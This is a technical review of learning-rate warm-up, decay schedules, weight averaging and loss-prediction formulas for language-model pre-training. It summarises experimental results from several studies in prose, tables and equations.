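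Kalra and colleagues trained small transformers with AdamW and a WSD schedule. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again during decay. This suggests that the learning rate also controls the sharpness. When a step is too large for a sharp region, the weights bounce out of it and tend to settle somewhere flatter. A gradual warm-up may therefore flatten the surface in small, safe stages, rather than just keep steps small until it flattens.

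Both effects probably operate. Alimisis and colleagues varied the constant learning rate and the initialisation of a 70-million-parameter model, and sharpness always stopped its initial fall at about the same loss. If the learning rate were the only cause, that loss should have changed. About 20% of the total reduction in loss happened during the initial fall in sharpness.

After its early fall, sharpness rises again, at least when the learning rate decays. Kalra and colleagues examined saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues for such a model takes a great deal of computation, so they instead measured "critical sharpness", which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. It fell rapidly early on, then rose through the rest of pre-training and mid-training. Zhou and colleagues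 describe a move from sharp to flat regions, but they held the learning rate constant after warm-up, whereas OLMo-2's fell along a cosine. A falling learning rate allows more sharpness, so the two results are compatible.

Training can also remain stable above the limit estimated from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they built a quadratic approximation of the loss, corrected it for negative curvature, and simulated training on it at various learning rates. At many checkpoints, the actual learning rate was close to the highest one at which the simulation stayed stable. In one example, raising the learning rate by 20% made the simulation diverge, while the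 real loss stayed stable.

A learning rate far above the limit can raise the final loss even if the run doesn't diverge. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the actual rate averaged about ten times the estimated limit, and the run finished with a higher loss than runs at more moderate rates. Checking for divergence is therefore not enough to choose a warm-up.

### How long warm-up should last

If warm-up prevents large steps on a sharp surface, higher peak learning rates should need longer warm-ups. Zhou and colleagues found that the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁸, so the best warm-ups in that range all raised the learning rate by the same amount per step. The pattern did not continue at 2⁻⁷, where the best length was 1,024 steps, the same as at 2⁻⁸. With batches of 7.8 million tokens, that is about 8 billion tokens of warm-up.

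Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, studied how the best warm-up length also depends on the length of training. They trained Llama-style models with about 60, 100 and 350 million parameters for 128,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens. They tested 12 peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.008 on the two smaller models and nine from 0.0005 to 0.008 on the largest. Warm-ups ranged from none to 50,000 steps, or 64,000 for the largest model. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so they could measure a single run at many training lengths.

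The table gives the best warm-up they measured for the 60-million-parameter model, in steps.

| Peak learning rate | After 8,000 steps | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 384 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 128 | 768 | 768 | 1,500 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

At the lowest of these peak learning rates, the best warm-up is always short and barely changes until the run is quite long. At the highest, it grows from about 10% of an 8,000-step run to 23% of a 128,000-step run. The pattern was broadly the same with Muon on the 100-million-parameter model, where the best warm-up for a 128,000-step run was 2,000 steps at the lowest peak and 50,000 at the highest.

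The best runs overall combined high peaks with long warm-ups:

| Model | Peak learning rate | Warm-up | Share of run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.004 | 30,000 steps | 23% | 3.404 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 50,000 steps | 39% | 3.246 |
| 350 million | 0.004 | 40,000 steps | 31% | 2.983 |

The warm-up in the middle row is the longest in the grid for that model, so the true optimum could be longer still.

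These warm-ups are far longer than stability requires. For each setting, Topollai and Choromanska recorded the shortest warm-up that allowed training to succeed, and it was often much shorter than the one that gave the lowest loss. Adam's unreliable early estimates also make a poor explanation for the lengths, because v mostly reflected the last hundred or so steps in these runs, and a warm-up of 30,000 steps is hundreds of times longer.

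One explanation uses a quadratic loss with different curvatures in different directions. In a direction of low curvature, small steps only slow progress. In a direction close to the stability limit, where the learning rate η times the curvature λ is nearly 2, small steps can work better than large ones. If ηλ = 1.95 at the peak learning rate, each step multiplies the error by −0.95, which removes only about 10% of that direction's loss. During warm-up, ηλ passes through values around 1, where a single step removes nearly all the error. Averaged on a logarithmic scale over the whole warm-up, each step removes about 87% of that direction's loss. A longer warm-up gives up progress in low-curvature directions to remove error in high-curvature ones, and a higher peak learning rate puts more directions near the limit.

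This reproduces the pattern, but probably not its size. At ηλ = 1.95, the error would disappear within a few hundred steps even without warm-up. For it to last 100,000 steps, ηλ would have to be within about 0.00001 of 2. Cai and colleagues' checkpoints show that training often runs near the limit, but not that near.

Topollai and Choromanska describe a second mechanism that seems more plausible for long runs. Sampling noise transfers some error from steep directions to flat ones, where it shrinks very slowly. Large steps transfer more error for each unit they remove. In a two-direction example, the loss with a 20-step warm-up was higher than without warm-up until step 25, then settled at about a quarter of the value without warm-up.

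They summarise the trade-off in a formula for the loss after T steps with a warm-up of W steps:

L(W, T) = L_∞ + A·τ^−p + K·τ^−q·(W + w₀)^−s, with τ = T − W/2

L_∞ is the loss that training approaches, w₀ is a small constant that keeps the formula finite when W is zero, and A, K, p, q and s come from a separate fit for each model and peak learning rate. The learning rates in a linear warm-up add up to half the total for the same number of steps at the peak, so each warm-up step counts as half a step in τ. A longer warm-up raises the A term because training makes less progress, and it normally lowers the K term because less error persists.

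When W is much smaller than T, one more warm-up step costs about ½Ap·T^−(p+1) and saves about sK·T^−q·W^−(s+1). Setting these equal gives

W_best ∝ T^β, with β = (p + 1 − q)/(s + 1)

The best warm-up can therefore shrink to nothing, stay fixed, or grow as the run gets longer, depending on the exponents. Topollai and Choromanska fitted the formula to the first 32,000 steps of three runs per setting and used it to choose warm-ups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The resulting loss was on average 0.0025 above that of the best warm-up tested, compared with 0.014 for a fixed 1,000 steps and 0.013 for 10% of the run. Reusing the best warm-up fraction from a full grid of short runs did better, at 0.0017, so the main advantage of the formula is that it needs few runs.

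It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. The best warm-up for the 60-million-parameter model at a peak of 0.0005 was 0.6% of the longest run. The large models described earlier have similar peaks and similarly short warm-ups. However, Topollai and Choromanska found that a larger model at a given peak behaves somewhat like a smaller one at a higher peak. A rate that is low for 60 million parameters could be high for 500 billion, so the large models' warm-ups may be too short.

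### Final loss and learning-rate sweeps

Warm-up affects the loss reached within a fixed training budget, as well as speed and stability. Topollai and Choromanska compared two stable runs with the same high peak learning rate but warm-ups of different lengths. The run with the longer warm-up had a higher loss at first and a lower loss only after both runs had reached the peak rate, so its advantage did not come from avoiding instability.

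Decay could in principle erase such a difference. This was tested by lowering the learning rate to zero over 5,000 steps from five points in runs of the 100-million-parameter model. The best warm-up stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons and was longer after decay in the other eight. There is no comparable evidence about the converged loss. The fitted formula gives the same limit for every fixed warm-up length, but only because its form makes the warm-up term vanish as T grows.

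Because the warm-up affects the final loss, it is risky to fix its length before a learning-rate sweep, in which a researcher trains the same model at several peak learning rates and keeps the best. A short warm-up puts high peaks at a disadvantage, and a long one does the same to low peaks. Topollai and Choromanska tested this with million-step runs on the 100-million-parameter model, using smaller batches. The table gives the final validation loss, with the predicted warm-up length in brackets.

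| Peak learning rate | Warm-up of 1,000 steps | Warm-up of 10% | Warm-up predicted from short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 3.311 (800 steps) |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 3.338 (126,000 steps) |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 3.303 (451,000 steps) |

A sweep with a 1,000-step warm-up would select a peak learning rate of 0.0005, while a sweep with a 10% warm-up would select 0.005. The higher peak also performs better when each peak is used with the warm-up predicted for it.

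The warm-up rule can create a false trend in which longer runs seem to need lower peak learning rates. With 1,000 steps of warm-up, peaks of 0.0005 and 0.005 perform almost equally after 250,000 steps (3.370 and 3.371), and beyond that the lower peak performs better. When warm-up takes 10% of the training steps, the higher peak performs better at 250,000, 500,000 and a million steps. Other researchers have reported that the best peak falls as training gets longer, but Topollai and Choromanska point out that those studies used different warm-up rules.

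These numbers look noisy, though. At a peak learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss is 0.028 higher with the 10% warm-up than with the 1,000-step one, yet the summed learning rate is only about 5% lower. Given how slowly the loss was falling, that difference should raise it by about 0.002. The middle peak is also worse than both of its neighbours in every column, which is odd for a tuning curve. If each value comes from a single run, variation between runs could account for much of the reversal. The main grid is stronger evidence because it covers 33 combinations of model and peak. There too, capping the warm-up at 1,000 steps raised the loss at high peaks and sometimes changed which peak was best.

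For a scaling law, the bias is worse if it changes with scale. A fixed number of warm-up steps takes up a much larger share of a short run than of a long one, and an overlong warm-up in small runs helped distort one influential early law. Even a researcher who tunes the peak at every scale can get the wrong law if the warm-up rule makes low peaks look best at one end of the range and high peaks at the other. Tuning the warm-up and the peak together need not take much compute, because the optimum is fairly flat. In 124 of 132 comparisons, Topollai and Choromanska found more than one warm-up within 0.005 of the lowest loss, and typically four.

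## Why the learning rate is lowered before the end

Almost all developers lower the learning rate from its peak at some point after warm-up, because the loss drops quickly when they do. This seems to happen because a high learning rate moves the weights a long way but also keeps them noisy, while a low one lets the noise die down.

### The river-valley picture

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss surface to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The river runs gently downhill, and the weights have to follow it for the loss to keep falling in the long run. The simplest version has two weights:

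L(x, y) = ½λy² − gx

Here x is the distance along the river, y is the distance from the river up either wall, λ is the curvature of the walls and g is the slope of the river.

One step of SGD with learning rate η moves x forward by ηg, which lowers the loss by ηg². Meanwhile, gradient noise keeps pushing y away from zero. Just as in the earlier quadratic example, y bounces from wall to wall and adds a noise floor roughly proportional to η. A higher learning rate therefore gives faster progress along the river but keeps the weights higher up the walls.

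The table below gives the average loss for λ = 1, noise variance 1 and g² = 10⁻⁵, measured relative to the level of the river at the start.

| Schedule | After 9,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| Constant at 0.1 | 0.0173 | 0.0163 |
| 0.1, then linear decay to zero over the last 1,000 steps | 0.0173 | −0.0073 |

At step 9,000, the runs at 0.1 look much worse than the run at 0.01, although they have travelled ten times as far along the river. The decay then lowers the loss by about 0.025 in 1,000 steps, of which only 0.0005 comes from further movement along the river. The rest comes from the weights settling towards the bottom of the valley.

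The loss in WSD runs on real models follows this pattern, staying above that of a cosine run for most of training, then falling steeply once the decay begins and often ending slightly lower. The same picture suggests that starting the decay early wastes steps that could have made more progress at the higher learning rate, while starting very late leaves too little time to settle.

Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent without noise follows the river even if the river bends slowly, and that its progress depends on the sum of the learning rates. Their proof for noisy gradients needs the stronger assumptions that the river is straight and the noise acts only across the valley. That proof covers SGD but not AdamW, so for language models the evidence for the river-valley picture is mostly experimental.

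### Evidence for the valley

Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate and saved it at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights dipped in the middle, as one would expect if the checkpoints sat on opposite walls of a valley. They then went back to the first checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. Along the line from that checkpoint to the decayed model, the loss fell smoothly with no dip.

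In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) mapped the loss of a 210-million-parameter model in two dimensions. One axis ran from the checkpoint before the decay to the final model, and the other followed ten AdamW steps from the point they were examining. At the start of the decay, the map showed a clear valley along the first axis. The valley was fainter halfway through, and by the end there was only a basin. The choice of axes contributes a little to this pattern, because the first axis leads to the final model, where the loss has to be lower.

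These tests are good evidence for the walls but weaker evidence for the river, because noisy weights in an ordinary bowl would also produce a dip in loss between two checkpoints and a smooth fall during decay. A continued-training experiment by Wen and colleagues provides better evidence for hidden progress. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with either a cosine schedule or a schedule with a long constant phase, then on another 50 billion tokens with either of the two. Whichever schedule they used in the second half, the model that had spent most of the first half at a high learning rate ended with a lower loss. Two cosine cycles ended with a loss 0.04 higher than two constant-then-decay cycles. This suggests that models with similar losses at 50 billion tokens had travelled different distances along the river.

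It is less clear why language models would have such a valley. Wen and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences in how predictable the next token is. They studied an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best weights, the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name, so predictable tokens give flatter directions than uncertain ones. For example, the curvature is 0.18 for a city where 90% of people share one name and 10% share another, and 0.66 for a city with three names at 30%, 40% and 30%.

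They also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on sentences in this language. Decay reduced the loss more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388). For the predictable cities, the model with a constant learning rate had the lower loss. Both results fit the explanation, although the correlation is modest.

However, the valley does not seem to be specific to language. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the line test on a 160-million-parameter language model and a 334,000-parameter image classifier. Both showed the dip under a constant learning rate and the smooth fall during decay. When the decay began, the weights of both models also moved in a direction of higher curvature than they had just before it. Uncertain tokens may still shape the valley in language models, but a valley can also form without them.

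A competing explanation does not require the loss landscape to have a special shape. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* found that a standard upper bound for SGD on convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) drops during decay much like a language model's loss. Neural network losses are not convex, which made the match look like a coincidence, but Belloni and colleagues found that a weaker condition held at nearly all the points they sampled in both models. This condition requires the downhill direction at each point to lead at least partly towards the final weights.

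These two explanations are compatible because the two-weight valley above is a convex function. Evidence that training behaves as if the loss were convex is therefore consistent with a fairly straight river.

### How long the cosine should be

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the effect of a cosine schedule that is longer than the run by setting the cosine's length to between 1 and 5 times the number of training steps. The table gives the learning rate at which each run would stop, calculated from the cosine formula with a final value of 10% and no warm-up.

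| Length of cosine, relative to the run | Learning rate at the end of the run, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 91% |

At both run lengths tested, the final loss was clearly worse when the cosine schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run. This is roughly what the valley picture predicts. A schedule that is 10% too long barely changes the final learning rate, while one that is 50% too long leaves it more than three times as high as intended.

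The valley picture also explains why a checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run understates how well a shorter, fully decayed run would perform. Halfway through, the checkpoint's summed learning rate is about 1.5 times that of a fully decayed run of the same length and peak, so it has moved further along the river, but its loss is still higher because the weights have not settled.

Hoffmann and colleagues raised this objection to the work of Kaplan and colleagues, who trained all their models with a schedule planned for about 130 billion tokens. Losses measured partway through those runs were too high, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. How much this distorted the allocation exponent is a separate question.

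For each of 1,500 compute budgets, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" searched all its training curves for the run with the lowest loss at that budget. Every selected point came from the last 15% of a run. If mid-schedule losses were a fair guide to the loss achievable at a given budget, some of the best points should have come from the middle.

### Where the decay should end

In the experiment described earlier, with a 610-million-parameter model and about 12 billion tokens, Bergsma and colleagues also tested the usual cosine decay to 10% of the peak and several other schedules. The table gives each schedule's result at its own best peak learning rate.

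| Schedule after warm-up | Best peak learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear to zero | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.571 |
| Cosine to zero | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.574 |
| Cosine to 10% | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.590 |
| Linear to 10% | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.591 |
| Inverse square root | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.665 |
| Constant | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.711 |

The final learning rate matters much more here than the shape of the decay. Lowering it from 10% of the peak to zero reduces the loss by 0.016 to 0.020, while the choice between linear and cosine decay changes the loss by at most 0.003.

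Hoffmann and colleagues had found the opposite, that decay to 10% of the peak learning rate worked slightly better than decay to zero. The peak itself probably explains the disagreement, because they used peaks between 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, lower than any that Bergsma and colleagues tried. At the lowest peak in the newer experiment, 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, cosine decay to 10% also did better than cosine decay to zero, with a loss of 2.707 compared with 2.717. When the peak is low, there is less noise for the decay to remove, and smaller steps slow learning more.

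Bergsma and colleagues had the same problem in early tests with a different codebase. At the default peak learning rate, decay to 10% did better than decay to zero, and training diverged when they raised the peak. Decay to zero gave the lowest loss only after they switched to higher numerical precision, which let them use a higher peak.

The gap widens in longer runs. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter (about 136 billion tokens), linear decay to zero gave a loss 3.05% lower than linear decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. Both runs used the same peak, which probably exaggerates the gap. In the 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, using the same peak for both schedules raised the advantage of decaying to zero from 1.6% to 2.8%.

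The explanation they offer is that decay works as a form of averaging. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step, by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the weight-decay coefficient. Early updates therefore fade, and the final weights are a weighted average of all the updates in the run. The update at step i counts in proportion to

η_i · λ · (1 − η_{i+1}λ) · (1 − η_{i+2}λ) · … · (1 − η_Tλ)

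With a constant learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.1, the influence of an update fades over about 5,000 steps, so the final weights depend mostly on recent, noisy updates. Lowering the learning rate reduces the influence of the last updates and slows the fading of earlier ones, so the final weights average over more of the run. Cosine decay to zero spends longer than linear decay at very low learning rates, so its last updates have almost no influence, which could be why it performs slightly worse than linear decay.

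The formula treats the updates as fixed, but each one depends on the current weights. It also does not explain all of the benefit of lowering the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues note that linear decay to 10% spreads its average more evenly than WSD at the same peak, but WSD reached a lower loss at every peak they tested. They conclude that ending near zero has a separate benefit, which fits the idea of settling into a minimum.

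### A constant rate with a short decay

WSD's main attraction is that a developer can choose the length of the run late, so it is useful even if its loss only matches that of cosine, as it does in most tests. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 33 million to 360 million parameters, on roughly 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. Cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate and linear decay over the last 20% of training gave almost the same loss at every size and length. The losses also matched for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 12 billion tokens.

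Wen and colleagues tested a variant called WSD-S, which raises the learning rate again after each decay and continues from the decayed model instead of returning to the earlier checkpoint. They reasoned that the weights also move along the river during the decay, so training can keep that progress. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and decayed the learning rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The single WSD-S run and the separate cosine runs for each length differed in loss by at most 0.006.

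These comparisons slightly favor WSD because they use cosine decay to 10%, which is not the strongest form of cosine. When Hägele and colleagues let the cosine fall to zero, it matched their best WSD run. Linear decay to zero did better than WSD in the comparison by Bergsma and colleagues described earlier. A developer who knows the length of the run in advance will therefore probably get a slightly worse result by choosing WSD.

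Lower loss did not always bring better benchmark scores. In the 1-billion-parameter comparison described earlier, cosine to zero averaged 45.88, slightly below the 46.26 for cosine to 10%. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the model stops improving too early when the learning rate gets very low. The evidence for this is thin, because each score comes from a single run and cosine to zero led on two of the eight benchmarks by more than the 0.38 points it trailed by on average.

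How long the decay needs to be depends partly on the length of the run. With a 124-million-parameter model, WSD overtook cosine when the decay took between 10% and 20% of the steps, and much longer decays helped little more. In a run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a decay of 10,000 steps, only 5% of the run, was enough to match cosine almost exactly. The number of decay steps may therefore matter more than the percentage. Wen and colleagues warn that starting the decay just after a spike in the loss can raise the final loss by 0.01 or more.

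Dremov and colleagues studied why the shape of this short decay matters. They took one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model after 2.7 billion tokens and decayed it over the next 0.7 billion, nine times for each shape, with the data in a different order each time. They then averaged the weights of each shape's nine models. They measured variance, the noise left in each run, as the individual models' mean loss minus the averaged model's loss. They measured bias as how much worse the averaged model was than a model trained for longer on the same data.

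Decay shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had low bias and high variance, and shapes that dropped early had the reverse. In the valley picture, keeping the rate high moves the model further along the river but leaves it less time to settle. The 1-sqrt shape and a linear decay that begins with a sudden drop to 70% of the peak balanced bias and variance best. These two curves are very similar, so the square root itself probably isn't special. Raising β₂, which controls how long past squared gradients affect AdamW's updates, helped about as much during the decay as choosing a better shape.

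### Averaging weights instead of decaying

If the weights are bouncing between two walls, the average of several checkpoints should lie closer to the river than any one of them. A developer might therefore be able to avoid decay altogether by keeping the learning rate high, averaging recent weights whenever a usable model is needed, and continuing training from the unaveraged weights.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging greatly improved the loss of a 210-million-parameter model during the constant phase, but the averaged model remained worse than one with a proper decay. The best windows covered at most 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens. Longer windows would not help because the average sits about halfway along the stretch of river the weights covered during the window, so a long window removes more noise but uses older weights. If the river bends, the average can also land partway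 up a wall.

Averaging also lowered the loss in the middle of cosine runs. The averaged checkpoints mostly matched the losses of shorter cosine runs planned to end at those points. Averaging can therefore correct the mid-schedule losses described above, at least approximately, with little extra compute.

Dremov and colleagues tested a combination of the two methods, in which developers run several decays from one checkpoint and average the resulting models. The developers of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 used this technique. With four decays on separate data, the average was better than the individual models but worse than one longer run with the same total compute and data. The technique makes more sense when the decays can run in parallel and a single longer run would take too long.

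Schedule-free optimisers build the averaging into training. They keep a running average of the weights and compute each gradient at a point between that average and the current weights, so the average affects later updates. In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) argue that the schedule-free version of AdamW follows the river without a decay phase or the extra memory that separate weight averaging needs.

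Schedule-free AdamW's results have depended heavily on tuning. In the 210-million-parameter comparison by Hägele and colleagues, it did poorly with momentum settings of 0.9 and 0.95, and its loss rose towards the end. With 0.95 and 0.99 it did very well, but WSD still matched or beat it. The method's developers say that the best settings may depend on training length, which would bring back part of the problem the method is meant to solve. Defazio's later version beat linear decay at 1,000 tokens per parameter, so the method may be most useful in very long runs.

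### Raising the batch size instead of decaying

A developer can also reduce noise by using more text for each step. Zhou and colleagues compared this with lowering the learning rate in small Llama-style models. They began training with batches of 0.49 million tokens and a learning rate of about 0.001, then either cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of that value or raised the batch size 16-fold, to 7.8 million tokens. The two changes produced nearly the same loss curves, no matter when in the run they were made.

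Cutting the learning rate fourfold and raising the batch size fourfold after 10 billion tokens gave almost the same curve as cutting the learning rate 16-fold or raising the batch size 16-fold. Cutting the learning rate fourfold without changing the batch size gave a noticeably different curve. The three matching runs had the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B.

The two-weight valley shows why this ratio should matter. The noise floor is roughly proportional to η/B, as in the earlier quadratic example. Progress per token along the river is also proportional to η/B, because training on D tokens takes D/B steps of length ηg, for a total distance of gηD/B. Dividing η by 16 therefore has the same effect on both parts of the loss as multiplying B by 16.

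This argument holds for SGD, and it is a little surprising that the result carries over to AdamW. If a gradient is mostly noise, making the batch 16 times larger makes the gradient about four times smaller. AdamW divides by the typical size of recent gradients, so it would cancel this reduction, and the larger batch should act more like a fourfold cut in the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues avoid this issue in their theory by treating AdamW's rescaling as fixed. Dremov and colleagues, however, found that the best learning rate during decay grew roughly as the square root of the batch size, which fits the fourfold prediction better. The learning-rate cut that matches a given increase in batch size may therefore depend on the model, the batch size and the stage of training.

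Zhou and colleagues also give the ratio a role in which minimum the weights end up in. In their analysis, training favours minima with a low value of

L + (τ/2) · log det H

where L is the loss at the minimum, H is its Hessian and τ is a noise level proportional to η/B. High noise favours wide minima, and low noise favours deep ones. The formula describes where the weights would be after an unlimited time at a fixed noise level, with enough noise to move between minima. Real runs are probably much too short for this, so it is better as a guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

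Developers can raise the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, so training can finish sooner if there is enough hardware. The increase should come late, for the same reason that decay should. In one comparison, a run that started with small batches and worked up to 7.8 million tokens needed only about a quarter as much text to reach nearly the same loss as a run that used 7.8 million throughout. However, a larger batch cannot fully replace decay to zero, because the batch would have to grow without limit.

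### When the best data comes last

Developers often save their most carefully selected text for the end of training, when the learning rate is lowest. A model learns little from text it sees at a learning rate near zero, so lowering the rate reduces the benefit of saving that text for last.

Bergsma and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring the loss of finished 610-million-parameter models on every training batch in its original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate or with decay to 10% had especially low loss on the last batches, while the model trained with decay to zero had its lowest loss on somewhat earlier batches. Dremov and colleagues found a similar U-shape in their decayed models, with the lowest loss before the end of the training data.

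The averaging formula predicts a dip of this kind. With linear decay to zero, an update made when a fraction u of the run remains has an influence proportional to

u · e^(−ηλTu²/2)

where η is the peak learning rate and T the number of steps. This is largest at u = 1/√(ηλT). For a peak of 0.002, weight decay of 0.1 and 50,000 steps, the most influential updates come with about 32% of the run left, and the last ones have almost no influence. The estimate is rough, but it shows why the very end could be a poor place for the best text.

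*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this by varying the learning rate and the order of the data together. The main model, which had 630 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were selected mathematical text. Some runs kept all the mathematics for the end, while others introduced it earlier and mixed it with web text, using the same total amount of each.

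The best order for the data depended on the learning-rate schedule. Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematical text when the learning rate decayed throughout the 21 billion tokens, but keeping all of it for the end was best when the rate stayed constant. The ranking reversed in the same way in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters. Saving data for the end can conflict with lowering the learning rate, because a rate that falls linearly from its peak to zero averages only 5% of the peak over the last tenth of the period.

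In all 19 sweeps, the best result came from keeping the learning rate at its peak after the good data arrived and decaying it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. Starting the decay when the good data arrived was too early. For the 630-million-parameter model with 10% mathematics, all of it at the end, the best schedule trains on about 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics at the peak rate and decays over the last 0.8 billion. The model then gets large updates from most of the good data and still has time to settle.

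A.X K2's developers began the decay when they switched to higher-quality data, and the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's developers decay the learning rate throughout mid-training. In the 2026 experiments, however, a decay that began when the good data arrived was always worse than a later one, and in the main tests of the mixture-of-experts model it was worse than no decay at all. But these results measure only loss on the selected text. In the main comparisons, loss on ordinary web text generally rose as the mathematics became more concentrated at the end, so a developer who wants a good general model might choose a different balance.

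## Formulas that predict loss from the whole schedule

The scaling law L(N, D) has no term for the learning rate, so it cannot predict how a different schedule would change a run's final loss. Several research groups have proposed formulas that take the learning rate at every step as input and give the loss at every step. The aim is to fit such a formula to one or two short runs, then use it to predict the loss of a longer run with an untried schedule.

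Formulas that predict loss from the whole schedule could save a lot of compute, because researchers could compare schedules by calculation and use each run's whole loss curve instead of only its last point. The formulas are also relevant to the claim about convergence, since each gives a limit for the loss as training continues.

### The annealing law

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed this formula for the loss after s steps:

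L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^−α − C·S₂

S₁ is the summed learning rate. S₂ measures how far the learning rate has fallen, with a delay. At each step i, a running total m keeps a fraction ρ of its previous value and adds the latest drop in the learning rate:

m_i = ρ·m_{i−1} + (η_{i−1} − η_i)

S₂ is the sum of all the values of m so far. L₀, A, C and α come from the fit (C is not compute here).

In a ten-step run with ρ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate of 1, S₁ is 10 and S₂ is 0. If the rate halves from step six, S₁ is 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.5. The running total m is 0.5 at step six, then 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and 0.328, so S₂ is about 2.05. The cut therefore lowers S₁ by 2.5 and raises S₂ by about 2.05. Early in training the lost S₁ matters more, but the benefit of each additional unit of S₁ shrinks as a power law, while each unit of S₂ always lowers the loss by C, so it is better to cut the rate late.

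The formula includes a memory of earlier learning-rate changes because the loss responds to them late. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for some time after the rate began to rise. Changing AdamW's β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 did not alter the delay, so the running average of squared gradients does not seem to cause it.

They set ρ to 0.999 and fitted the other constants to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant rate and one with cosine decay to zero. With a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the result was

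L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^−0.550 − 0.411·S₂

The table gives the final losses this formula predicts, ignoring warm-up.

| Steps | Constant | Cosine to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.921 | 2.978 |
| 20,000 | 2.828 | 2.840 |
| 100,000 | 2.711 | 2.667 |

The constant rate does better until about 25,000 steps, or 100 billion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues, however, found that decay to zero beat a constant rate after only 12 billion tokens, at every peak they tried. The low peak here probably explains much of the difference, since their gap was smallest at their lowest peak, 0.00025, and the peak here is lower still.

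With the same constants, the formula also gives the loss that a run converges to. As a run gets longer, the S₁ term goes to zero and S₂ approaches the total fall in the learning rate divided by 1 − ρ. The limiting loss is 2.628 for a constant rate, 2.554 for decay to 10% of the peak and 2.546 for decay to zero. Under this formula, the converged loss depends on the final learning rate but not on the path the schedule takes to it, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues claimed. As with the formula of Xie and colleagues, this is weak support for their claim, because the limit follows from the form of the equation.

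Tissue and colleagues used the fit to predict full loss curves for several 60,000-step schedules, including one that repeatedly brought the learning rate back up, and report a mean error of about 0.2%. They also report accurate predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a run ten times longer than the one they fitted.

A more demanding test was whether the formula could predict which decay shape works best. Hägele and colleagues had found that 1-sqrt decay beat other shapes regardless of the decay's length. The formula predicted that 1-sqrt would beat a cosine-shaped decay over the last 10% of a run but lose to it over the last 50%. Runs of 50,000 steps confirmed both predictions. For ordinary WSD schedules, the formula predicts that the best decay length is about 10 to 20% of the run.

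An error of 0.2% is about 0.005 at these losses, which is small enough to distinguish a constant rate from a good decay in a long run. But the 0.0125 difference between linear decay and WSD reported earlier is only two or three times as large. The savings in compute are also uncertain. Tissue and colleagues calculate that collecting 100 points for an ordinary scaling law takes 5.05 million steps with cosine schedules, while a single 50,000-step run gives more than 100 points with under 1% as many steps. But neighbouring points on one curve share the same random seed and almost the same weights, so they contain much less information than points from 100 separate runs.

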